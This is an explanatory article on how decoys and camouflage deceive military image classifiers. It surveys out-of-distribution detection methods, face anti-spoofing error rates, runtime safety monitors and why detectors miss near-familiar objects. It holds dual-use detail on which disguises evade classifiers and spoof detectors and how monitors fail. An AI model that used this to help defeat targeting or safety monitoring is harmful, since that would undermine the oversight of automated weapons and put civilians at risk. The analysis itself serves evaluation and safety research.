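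This shows that a false radar signature can use up ammunition, but not that decoys fool image classifiers. Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk and later founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in their success. He still writes that the effect on automated classifiers is his proposal, "not an observed result". He did see deception work on people. In January 2025, he pretended over the radio to be inside a trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out to check it, apparently with a prisoner.

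### Can software recognise a decoy that deceives people?

Some developers believe that software is better than people at recognizing decoys and disguises. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, states that AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, because it doesn't get tired and picks up subtle differences that people may miss. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell such software, and it gives no test results for decoys.

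The same study also lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing challenges for automatic target recognition, and states that they confound both algorithms and human operators. Both statements could be true of different decoys. Developers can train a network to recognise an inflatable tank once they have enough pictures of that design, and the network may detect a seam or an odd reflection faster than a tired analyst. It has no such pictures of a new design. Maurin likewise expects that a fake signature may work when a system first encounters it, but that a system trained on confirmed fakes will recognise it.

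CSIS reports that a team in Ukraine's defence ministry keeps a separate set of validation images, which could test part of this claim. For a given type of tank, the set includes examples in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes or behind an anti-drone net. Results broken down by disguise would show how much each one reduces accuracy, but the study includes none.

Retraining works only if the sensor records some difference between the decoy and the real object. Let $N_{\text{real}}$ and $N_{\text{decoy}}$ be the numbers of real tanks and decoys in an area. Given an image $x$ of one of them, the probability that it shows a real tank is

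$$P(\text{real}\mid x)=\frac{N_{\text{real}}\,P(x\mid\text{real})}{N_{\text{real}}\,P(x\mid\text{real})+N_{\text{decoy}}\,P(x\mid\text{decoy})}$$

If decoys and tanks produce the same images equally often, an image can't help a classifier tell them apart. With 10 tanks and 30 decoys, the probability that an image shows a real tank is 25%, however good the classifier is. If tanks are five times as likely as decoys to show a warm engine, detecting a warm engine raises the probability to 62.5%. This is one reason to combine several kinds of sensor, and it is also why decoy makers try to imitate heat and radio emissions as well as shape.

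Software that checks for unfamiliar inputs might therefore flag a striped truck but would probably miss a very good decoy, because the decoy looks like a typical tank.

### How long a new disguise works

Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to have a short life. Ukraine would need to retrain its classifiers on thousands of images of striped trucks, after which Russia could change the pattern and the cycle would start again. The length of the advantage is roughly

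$$T=t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{collect}}+t_{\text{train}}+t_{\text{deliver}}$$

where the terms are the times the opponent needs to notice the disguise, collect and label images of it, retrain the model, and install the new version. If the response takes 15 days and the painters change the pattern every 60 days, each pattern works for a quarter of its life. If they change it every 15 days, the opponent never catches up, unless training on old patterns helps with new ones.

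A new disguise can take a long time to notice, because the software gives no alert when it misses a truck. Someone has to see the truck in the video or hear about it another way. The stripes were easy to notice because Russian bloggers posted pictures of them, but a subtler change might go unnoticed for months.

Collecting images is probably the slowest part of retraining a model. Maven's contractors retrained models overnight in 2022, so computing need not add much delay. According to CSIS, the developers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone. They then update all the stations remotely. Images of a rare truck could take longer to collect, and thousands of frames from one video would mostly be near-copies. The painters also face a trade-off, since every extra truck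 they paint gives the opponent more training images.

Developers can try to prepare for new patterns by training algorithms on computer-generated ones. Newdick notes that they can do this rapidly in digital environments, but that it is unclear how hard it would be to cope with an endless supply of new patterns. Moore has warned that programmers could spend a lot of time on this and gain very little once the next pattern appeared.

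Little is known about how far this cycle has gone in Ukraine. Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but would not comment on specifics. RFE/RL suggested that the swirling pattern might be a second stage, after the zebra stripes. But Newdick had recorded both patterns by 1 June, days after the first photographs appeared, which was probably too soon for the swirls to be a response to retraining.

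Retraining can also make a disguised vehicle easier to detect. Newdick points out that developers could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on a pattern may flag similar things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a print on a building. On a road where civilian trucks far outnumber striped ones, even a low rate of such errors could mean that most of the flagged trucks are civilian.

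Making a model resistant to disguise conflicts with protecting civilians. To recognise a truck under any paint, a model has to ignore differences in appearance, some of which may distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that developers who train a model on military buses would not want it to generalise to school buses.

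### What tests of face recognition show

Deception is easier to measure in face recognition, because testers can stage thousands of attacks without endangering anyone. In a presentation attack, a person tries to pass as someone else or avoid recognition by showing the camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. Many systems therefore include a spoof detector, which decides whether the face is genuine before the system tries to identify it.

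The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test such detectors and report the results. It defines two error rates, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):

$$\text{APCER}_s=\frac{\text{attacks of type }s\text{ accepted as genuine}}{\text{all attacks of type }s}$$

$$\text{BPCER}=\frac{\text{genuine faces rejected as attacks}}{\text{all genuine faces}}$$

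In a test of decoys, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) would be the share of dummies that the software accepts as real tanks, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) would be the share of real tanks that it dismisses as dummies. Testers must calculate APCER separately for each type of attack. Otherwise, a detector that stops every printed photograph could have a good average despite being weak against masks.

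In *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (2019), Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues tested how well a spoof detector catches types of attack missing from its training. They collected videos of 13 types. For each type, they trained the detector on the other 12 and tested it on the one left out. The table shows six of the results and the average for all 13.

| Type missing from training | Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine faces rejected (BPCER) |
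|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| Video on a screen | 1.0% | 18.6% |
| Mannequin head | 3.8% | 11.6% |
| Silicone mask | 24.5% | 12.8% |
| Transparent mask | 58.6% | 13.4% |
| Make-up that hides identity | 73.2% | 23.0% |
| Average of all 13 types | 17.1% | 16.6% |

The detector rejected every printed photograph though it had trained on none, perhaps because its training data included paper masks and pieces of printed faces. It accepted most of the transparent masks and nearly three quarters of the faces in disguising make-up, which leaves much of the real skin visible. An attacker who knew this would choose make-up, so the average of 17.1% would greatly understate the risk.

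Later detectors have lowered the average error on these videos, but performance is still uneven. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported tests of 82 software-based spoof detectors from 45 developers on nine types of attack. Some developers' detectors caught two or three types well, but none caught all nine.

Face recognition also has advantages that a targeting system lacks. The person usually stands close to the camera, the software can prompt them to turn their head, and a traveller rejected by an airport gate can go to an officer. A drone may have only a few seconds of distant video and cannot prompt its target to move. No public test reports these two error rates for inflatable tanks, mannequins or striped trucks.

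## How does a system flag unfamiliar inputs, and how often does it succeed?

A classifier assigns one of its labels to every image, so one trained only on tanks and trucks will label a combine harvester as a tank or a truck. Developers can add out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which estimates whether an image belongs to the training distribution. If the detector flags an image, the system can pass it to a person or take no action. Detectors catch most objects that look nothing like those in the training data, but they often miss objects that closely resemble them.

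### A score and a threshold

An OOD detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each image, which should be higher for less familiar images, and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that covers about 40 methods, write the rule as

$$G(x)=\begin{cases}\text{unfamiliar} & \text{if } S(x)\ge\lambda\\ \text{familiar} & \text{if } S(x)<\lambda\end{cases}$$

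A lower threshold flags more unfamiliar objects but also more familiar ones. Researchers usually report two measures of how well a score separates the two groups.

AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three familiar trucks score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar harvesters score 3 and 5. The harvester scores higher in five of the six possible truck-harvester pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

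To calculate FPR@95, the developer sets the threshold $\lambda$ so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measures the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar, and its detector has an FPR@95 of 60%. The detector flags 400 of the unfamiliar images and passes the other 600. It also wrongly flags 450 of the 9,000 familiar images, so fewer than half of its 850 flags are correct. Unfamiliar images still make up 6.6% of the images that pass, compared with 10% before the check.

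The alarms become less useful when unfamiliar objects are rare. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects were unfamiliar, the same detector would flag 4 unfamiliar objects and about 500 familiar ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct, and an operator might soon ignore them.

AUROC can make a detector look much better than FPR@95 does. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, an FPR@95 of 60% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.84. Papers also define FPR@95 differently. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar images as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

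### What the scores measure

The simplest detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017, uses the classifier's top softmax score:

$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x)=1-\max_k p_k(x)$$

It needs nothing beyond the classifier and adds almost no computing time. But the score stays the same if every class fits the image equally worse. The energy score does change:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

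For the truck with raw numbers 4, 3 and 1, the energy is −4.35. If each number were 10 lower, the energy would rise to 5.65. This score takes just as little computation.

Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers $\phi(x)$ from which its last layer computes the raw class numbers. The Mahalanobis score measures how far these features are from the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

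$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within classes, so a deviation raises the score more in a direction where training images vary little. If the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 4 in another, a deviation of 4 adds 16 to the score in the first and 1 in the second. A recent version, Mahalanobis++, first rescales every feature vector to length 1. The developer needs labelled training images to calculate the class averages and the matrix. For a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the averages and the matrix take up about 25 megabytes.

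The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the $k$-th closest training image in a stored collection:

$$S_{\text{neighbour}}(x)=\lVert\hat\phi(x)-\hat\phi_{(k)}\rVert$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the feature list rescaled to length 1. This method makes no assumption about the shape of each class, but it needs much more memory. Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues found that the method could also take far longer to run than simple scores, and they warn that stored features can expose private training data. Someone who recovers a weapon's wreckage could use them to learn about its training images.

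### Training with sample outliers

Developers can also show the network examples of unfamiliar objects during training and teach it to be unsure about them. The usual method, outlier exposure, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct labels on familiar images. The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same score on an outlier, and $\beta$ sets the second term's weight. The method adds no computation when the network is in use, but developers have to retrain the network and find suitable outliers.

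Zhang and colleagues found that outliers help mainly when they resemble the unfamiliar images in the test. *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) therefore generates outliers from familiar photographs by changing the object while keeping much of the background. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the method reached an AUROC of about 0.88 for new classes that look similar to the familiar ones, roughly six points above the methods it was compared with.

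A detector fitted on outliers may learn to recognise the dataset they came from. Lee and Kang (2026) tested this in *Dataset identity, not novelty* by fitting detectors on some outlier datasets and scoring them on another. One detector, a linear model of the network's features, had an AUROC of 0.989 on new images from a dataset it had been fitted on, but 0.917 on an unseen dataset. A score fitted without outliers reached 0.891, so the detector lost most of its apparent advantage on the unseen dataset. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the fitted detector fell from 0.945 to 0.747, while the score fitted without outliers reached 0.808.

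A developer who fitted a detector on pictures of harvesters and tested it on more harvesters could make the same mistake. Lee and Kang found, however, that using outliers to choose a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results.

### Detectors that compare images with words

Vision-language models such as CLIP can compare an image with any written name. A method called NegLabel gives the model the names of the familiar classes and a long list of other things. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, write its familiarity score as

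$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c}e^{h(x)^{\top}t_c/\tau}}{\sum_{c}e^{h(x)^{\top}t_c/\tau}+\sum_{m}e^{h(x)^{\top}\hat t_m/\tau}}$$

Each product measures how similar the image $h(x)$ is to a familiar name $t_c$ or another name $\hat t_m$, and $\tau$ is 0.01. A low score means the image is probably unfamiliar. An older method, MCM, uses only the familiar names and takes the highest softmax score.

Suppose a harvester has a similarity of 0.25 to "civilian truck" and 0.28 to "combine harvester". If these are the only two names on the list, its score is 0.05 and the detector flags it. If "tractor", with a similarity of 0.20, replaces "combine harvester", the score is 0.99 and the detector doesn't flag it. The developer needs no outlier images but has to anticipate the right words. The model can process the names in advance, so most of the computation during use comes from running the vision-language model.

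### Results on easy and hard tests

Researchers call unfamiliar images far-OOD if they differ greatly from the familiar ones and near-OOD if they resemble them. For ImageNet classifiers, OpenOOD's far tests include plants and surface textures, while its near tests use objects from other classes. The table shows average AUROC for a ResNet-50 network.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
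| Softmax | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH (energy after trimming features) | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH beat softmax by more than ten points on the far tests but by only about two on the near ones. A gap between near and far is expected, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet tests by how difficult they were for detectors. They sorted the CIFAR-100 tests by content, and softmax did slightly worse on the far tests (0.778), which include handwritten digits and house numbers, than on the near ones (0.803).

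In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), no detector performed best on every dataset. ViM, which combines a model's features with its raw class scores, had an AUROC of 0.980 on textures. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD set (one that resembles the training data), ViM scored only 0.655, while softmax scored 0.721.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (*ImageNet-OOD*, 2023) suspected that some detectors were responding to differences in photographic style. They collected 31,807 images of new classes from the same source as ImageNet's photographs and checked them by hand. On this set, the best of the newer detectors beat softmax by less than one point, 0.807 to 0.798. The lead had been 5.5 points on an older test that used photographs from another source.

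Results on the established tests have since improved greatly. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large recent classifier, and reported the best one for each test. The last column applies that detector's FPR@95 to the earlier example with 1,000 unfamiliar objects.

| Unfamiliar images | FPR@95 | Unfamiliar objects passed |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% | 12 |
| NINCO (hand-checked new classes) | 16.9% | 169 |
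| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 188 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 331 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 650 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because nobody can choose the best detector for an unfamiliar object before it appears. EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD take their classes, so its training data probably included many of the "unfamiliar" classes.

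Fi-ImageNet-1k, the hardest test, deliberately uses 655 images of objects that ImageNet's makers had mistaken for members of its classes. For example, they had labelled a Denison barb, a small fish, as an electric ray. A military detector could face the same difficulty with a civilian vehicle built on a military chassis.

Larger models helped only a little on this test. The best FPR@95 was 80.2% for ResNet-50 and 64.4% for a network with about 260 times as many parameters. Vision-language models did better with a good list of names. Their average FPR@95 was 74.6% with names from a general dictionary and 58.6% when a language model listed close relatives of each familiar class. The best single model reached about 51%. The average fell to 13.8% when the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, so the models could tell most of the objects apart, but only with the right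 names.

### A snowy tank and a new vehicle

Standard tests include familiar objects only in ordinary pictures. Full-spectrum tests also include familiar objects in unusual conditions, and the detector should still accept them. For example, it should accept a tank in snow as familiar but flag a new type of vehicle even in clear weather.

Most detectors do much worse when the familiar images are more varied. Zhang and colleagues added blurred and otherwise corrupted images, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs to the familiar ImageNet images. The near-OOD AUROC of softmax fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other methods also fell by more than 0.10. Training on varied, artificially altered images helped, but the best combination reached only 0.697.

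Newer methods have the same problem. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) introduces a detector that examines which objects appear together in an image. Its average AUROC over five near and far tests fell from 0.878 in the standard setting to 0.774 in the full-spectrum setting, and its FPR@95 rose from 38.7% to 55.7%. It was still the best of the ten methods compared. *ClusterMine* (2025) argues that it is unclear how robust recent advances in CLIP-based detectors are.

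A full-spectrum average includes many ordinary images, which can hide how badly a detector handles the altered ones. Yang and colleagues compared sketches of familiar objects with photographs of new objects. The AUROC was 0.464 for softmax and 0.263 for the nearest-neighbour score. The nearest-neighbour detector therefore rated the familiar object as less familiar than the new one about 74% of the time.

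Even a small change to an image can make a detector rate it as less familiar. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence. ViM rated the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the images of new classes, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6% of them. A drone descending towards a tank could produce a similar change.

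An alarm can be useful even when the object belongs to a known class, for example if stripes on a truck cause the classifier to mislabel it. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested how well each score separated correct labels from wrong ones, whatever the cause of the error. Plain softmax did best in all five comparisons. A buyer has to decide whether a detector should flag new kinds of objects or labels that are probably wrong, because the best detector for one may not be the best for the other.

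### Object detectors, lidar and radar

An OOD score can check only the boxes that an object detector draws, so an unfamiliar object with no box is never flagged. Suppose a detector misses 500 of 1,000 unfamiliar objects and the OOD check has an FPR@95 of 60% on the rest. The check flags 200 and passes 300 as familiar. The usual AUROC and FPR@95 leave out the 500 that the detector missed.

Montoya and colleagues propose measuring the share of unfamiliar objects that a system finds and the share that it labels as a known class. They also found that the standard benchmark's "unfamiliar" images contained people and other known objects, so it counted some correct detections as errors. In their corrected version, detectors located unfamiliar objects more easily when the objects resembled known classes, but also confused them with those classes more often. A targeting system might therefore label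 an unfamiliar type of civilian truck as military and miss an unusual piece of farm machinery.

Lidar and other 3D sensors measure shape and distance, which could help reveal a new object. But in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) explain that real scans are sparse and incomplete, and that the same object can look very different from another position or distance. This makes it harder to draw a boundary around familiar objects. Of the 21 evaluation datasets they list, only one consists of radar data.

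*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists handling new target types, imaging conditions and sensors among the requirements for recognising targets in radar images. In one of the few relevant tests, from *GEPC* (2026), radar images of empty sea count as familiar and images with ships count as unfamiliar. This tests whether a method detects a ship against the water, but not whether a system trained on warships would flag an unfamiliar type of ferry.

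### Monitors in a safety case

Safety engineers plan to use OOD detectors as runtime monitors, which check a system while it operates. The developer has to present a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe in specified conditions, called the operational design domain. These conditions might include a region, a range of weather and the kinds of object the system should handle.

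Hodge and colleagues use a car's traffic-sign reader to show why one check is not enough. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that the data covered. The safety case should state what the system does after each alarm, how engineers assess its effect and how they correct the cause.

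In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) propose using three separate monitors and apply them to software that finds runways for landing aircraft. The first checks whether conditions such as weather and position are within the system's operating domain. The second, an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, compares the image with the training data. The third looks for signs that the model is about to make an error, even on a familiar kind of image. They note that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, since a model can be right about a new kind of image and wrong about an ordinary one.

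A safety case also needs numbers. According to *CUBICS* (2026), runtime monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, without giving a probability of failure. A developer could estimate the number of wrong actions as

$$N_{\text{wrong}}=N_{\text{unfamiliar}}\times\text{FPR}\times q$$

where $q$ is the share of passed unfamiliar objects that the classifier labels as targets with enough confidence to act. With 1,000 unfamiliar objects and $q=0.1$, an FPR of 1.2% would lead to about one wrong action, and an FPR of 65% would lead to 65. EVA02-L had both rates, the first on plants and the second on Fi-ImageNet-1k. To choose between them, the developer would need to know which unfamiliar objects the system is going to meet.

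## Why do these detectors miss, and can the misses be removed?

Researchers have proposed dozens of unfamiliarity scores, but on hard tests all of them still rate many new objects as familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a better formula will not solve this. An OOD detector is meant to detect whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a detector built on a classifier measures either how far the image's features are from those of the training images or how unsure the classifier is about the label. Both quantities often rise when an object is new, which is why these detectors work as well as they do, but nothing in the classifier's training guarantees that rise.

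### Features that leave out the difference

Training rewards a classifier only for features that separate the known classes from one another. Li and colleagues trained a network on small photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. A network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning anything that distinguishes a cat from a dog. When the researchers showed it dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

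To measure how well a network's features can distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images, the researchers trained an "oracle," a linear classifier that learns from labeled examples of both. They then tested it on new images from the same two collections. A real detector never gets these labels. They assume that no score based on the same features could do better than the oracle, so they count 1 minus its AUROC as irreducible error. On challenging collections, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups.

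Calling the misses "irreducible" is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find a difference that a linear one misses. But the room for improvement seems small. When Lee and Kang replaced their linear detector with a small neural network, the average AUROC on collections used for fitting rose only from 0.989 to 0.991. These averages include easy collections, and they suggest that the features usually contain some difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

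Finding that difference in advance is harder. Most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of new object and only add noise to a distance score. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished a given collection of new objects, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. But for one network, keeping only the 32 best directions for ImageNet-OOD, the hand-checked set of new classes, made the score worse at detecting textures and plants.

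Lee and Kang derived how much separation a linear detector loses when it meets a collection that its developer did not fit it on:

$$d'_{\text{fitted}}-d'_{\text{new}}=\lVert\Delta\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

Here $d'$ is the distance between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar images, in standard deviations. $\Delta$ is the shift in average features from the familiar images to the new collection, and $\theta$ is the angle between this shift and the average shift of the collections in the fitting data. The detector loses nothing if the two shifts point the same way and everything if they are at right angles. For detectors that used all of a network's features, the average cosine was about 0.49, so the formula predicts a loss of about half, and the measured loss was somewhat smaller. Much of the oracle's advantage therefore comes from advance information about which collection it will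 be tested on, which is not available to a detector in the field.

### Doubt about the label is a different thing

Confidence-based detectors can miss unfamiliar images because a classifier may be as confident about them as about familiar ones, or even more so. Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs that fit several labels with ImageNet-OOD and found that confidence-based scores separated them with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers also labelled pictures of striped textures as confidently as they labelled familiar objects, and the scores did no better than chance. In a smaller test, a network trained to distinguish cars from trucks labelled clear pictures of dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

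Across 14 ImageNet models and three collections of unfamiliar images, the softmax score's FPR@95 averaged 66.5%. Three other confidence-based scores also averaged over 60%.

Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, tested detectors on untrained networks with random weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so every AUROC should have been about 0.5. Instead, the detectors responded to the blur and noise themselves, rating blurred photographs as less familiar than clean ones and noisy photographs as more familiar.

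The same researchers also examined why max-logit, a score equal to the classifier's highest raw output for any class, had slightly outperformed softmax at detecting new classes. It did better because it rated mislabelled objects from known classes as more familiar than softmax did, though it was no better at ranking new objects as unfamiliar. Rating mislabelled objects as more familiar raises AUROC for detecting new classes but makes the score worse at warning of errors.

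### The usual remedies

Some methods combine distance and confidence, in the hope that each will catch what the other misses. Li and colleagues tested an established combination, ViM, and a simple sum of the Mahalanobis and softmax scores. The sum helped some models with textures, but neither method was consistently better than its parts on other datasets. If a model gives a dog and a cat the same features, it also gives them the same raw class scores, so a combined score can't tell them apart.

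Outlier exposure, which trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on sample outliers, does add new information. In a test on a CIFAR-10 classifier, it improved detection of most kinds of new object, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. It also reduced accuracy on familiar objects under covariate shift by over 10%. A targeting system trained this way might flag more unfamiliar vehicles but mislabel more ordinary trucks in snow.

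A developer can instead add an "unknown" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It correctly put bottles and cans in the unknown class, since they resemble cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Ensembles train several networks and check whether they disagree. If $p$ is one network's list of class scores and $H$ measures how evenly a list is spread, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

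$$H(\text{average of }p)=\text{average of }H(p)+\text{disagreement}$$

Suppose one network scores an image 0.9 for tank and 0.1 for truck, while another gives the reverse. The total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, of which 0.37 is disagreement. If both networks say 0.9 for tank, the disagreement is zero, even if the image shows a harvester. Networks tend to agree more as training data grows, and with unlimited data the disagreement would disappear, even though new kinds of object would still exist. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a statistical approximation that represents many possible versions of a network's last layer. Its OOD detection got worse as the training set grew, until it was about as good as a single network's. This is a strong objection in principle to relying on disagreement, but it matters less for rare military targets, where data are scarce and disagreement may still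 be informative.

Larger models with broader pretraining do better. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR@95 of softmax was 77.4% for ResNet-50 and 56.2% for ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on internet images. Max-logit reduced the larger model's figure to 44.8%. But the oracle's error for ViT-G/14 was still over 5%, and practical detectors did worse. Detection improved sharply for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes the supposedly new classes. Pretraining on as many vehicles as possible could help a targeting system in the same way, but it wouldn't help with a vehicle that nobody has photographed.

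Improving a classifier's accuracy alone does not reliably fix the misses. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that average OOD detection performance rises and then falls as classifiers become more accurate. Some training methods that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, compress the features, which makes those of familiar and new objects overlap more.

### Modelling the images themselves

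Generative models seem to avoid the problem, because they learn how likely each image is under the training distribution, $p(x)$, without any classes. But whether an image is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{unfamiliar})}{p(x)}$$

and a model of familiar images knows only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers in place of images. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers treats any number far from 0 as unlikely, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A bad model that puts the centre of the familiar numbers far to the left treats every larger number as less likely, and its AUROC is about 0.92. If the unfamiliar numbers were around −2 instead, the bad model's AUROC would be 0.08. The best detector depends on where the unfamiliar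 data are, and familiar data cannot reveal that.

The same conflict appears with real images. Li and colleagues fitted a statistical model to ImageNet features, and when they made it fit less well, its OOD detection steadily improved. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, detected plants fairly well but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct the textures accurately although it had never trained on them.

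*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) proved a related limit for detectors that learn without labels. These detectors learn a substitute task, such as matching two altered copies of one photograph. An idealised network discards the features that define the classes if the task doesn't require them. The researchers tested this by withholding a quarter of the classes in three datasets and treating them as unfamiliar. The table shows AUROC.

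| Detector | Facial expressions | Car models | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, trained with labels | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Nearest neighbour, trained without labels | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Diffusion model, trained without labels | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, a vision-language model | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

The label-free detectors performed close to chance on faces and cars. CLIPN did well on cars, whose makes and models often appear in the captions it was trained on. It did worse than chance on expressions, perhaps because words such as "angry" also appear in captions for pictures without a face, like a clenched fist. A vision-language model might therefore recognise a well-documented tank but do poorly on military vehicles that are rarely named in captions.

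### Are the tests at fault?

Some apparent failures come from badly built tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but the network had been trained on them, so accepting them was correct. When Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

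This flaw probably doesn't explain the results of Li and colleagues. Balachandran devised a check for the flaw and applied it to 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar collections. The check flagged only one, which was already known to be hard. In 19 tests without the flaw, a linear model given the answers had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without the answers matched its performance.

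Ambiguous images explain some of the remaining errors. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) examined new objects that its detector had confidently accepted as familiar. In the ImageNet tests, many of the images contained a familiar object or something very hard to tell from one. In the medical and industrial tests, most were real errors in which the detector confused similar things. Weapons are probably closer to the medical and industrial tests, because a targeting system also has to separate a narrow range of similar objects.

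Training on only one kind of image can also cause misses. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector for medical images had an FPR@95 of 53% on handwritten digits, which look nothing like medical images. The paper explains this with a theorem about networks that keep only the information they need for their task. If every training image is an X-ray, that fact doesn't help predict the disease, so such a network will discard it. Real networks discard less than the theorem assumes, but they have the same tendency. A classifier trained only on thermal images of vehicles might fail to detect that an image is not thermal.

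Their remedy uses two networks. A general pretrained network first checks whether the image is of the right kind, and then the specialised classifier's detector looks for new classes. The pretrained network is very good at the first task, with an FPR@95 of 0.9% on images from outside the domain. On new classes within the domain, its FPR@95 was 79.7%, so it cannot do the second task. The combination could reject a handwritten digit, but it would depend on the specialised detector to reject an unfamiliar truck, and the objection of Li and colleagues applies to that detector.

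### When can any method succeed?

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked what an algorithm could achieve if it learned only from familiar examples. A "world" here is a pair of distributions, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar inputs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is learnable over a set of worlds if a single algorithm can get as close as we like to the lowest possible error in each world, given enough familiar examples from it.

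No algorithm can learn the best detection rule in every possible world from training examples that contain only familiar objects. Suppose a familiar truck and a new type of vehicle can produce the same image. The best rule accepts that image if the new vehicles are rare and flags it if they are common. The training examples contain no new vehicles and look the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot determine which rule is best.

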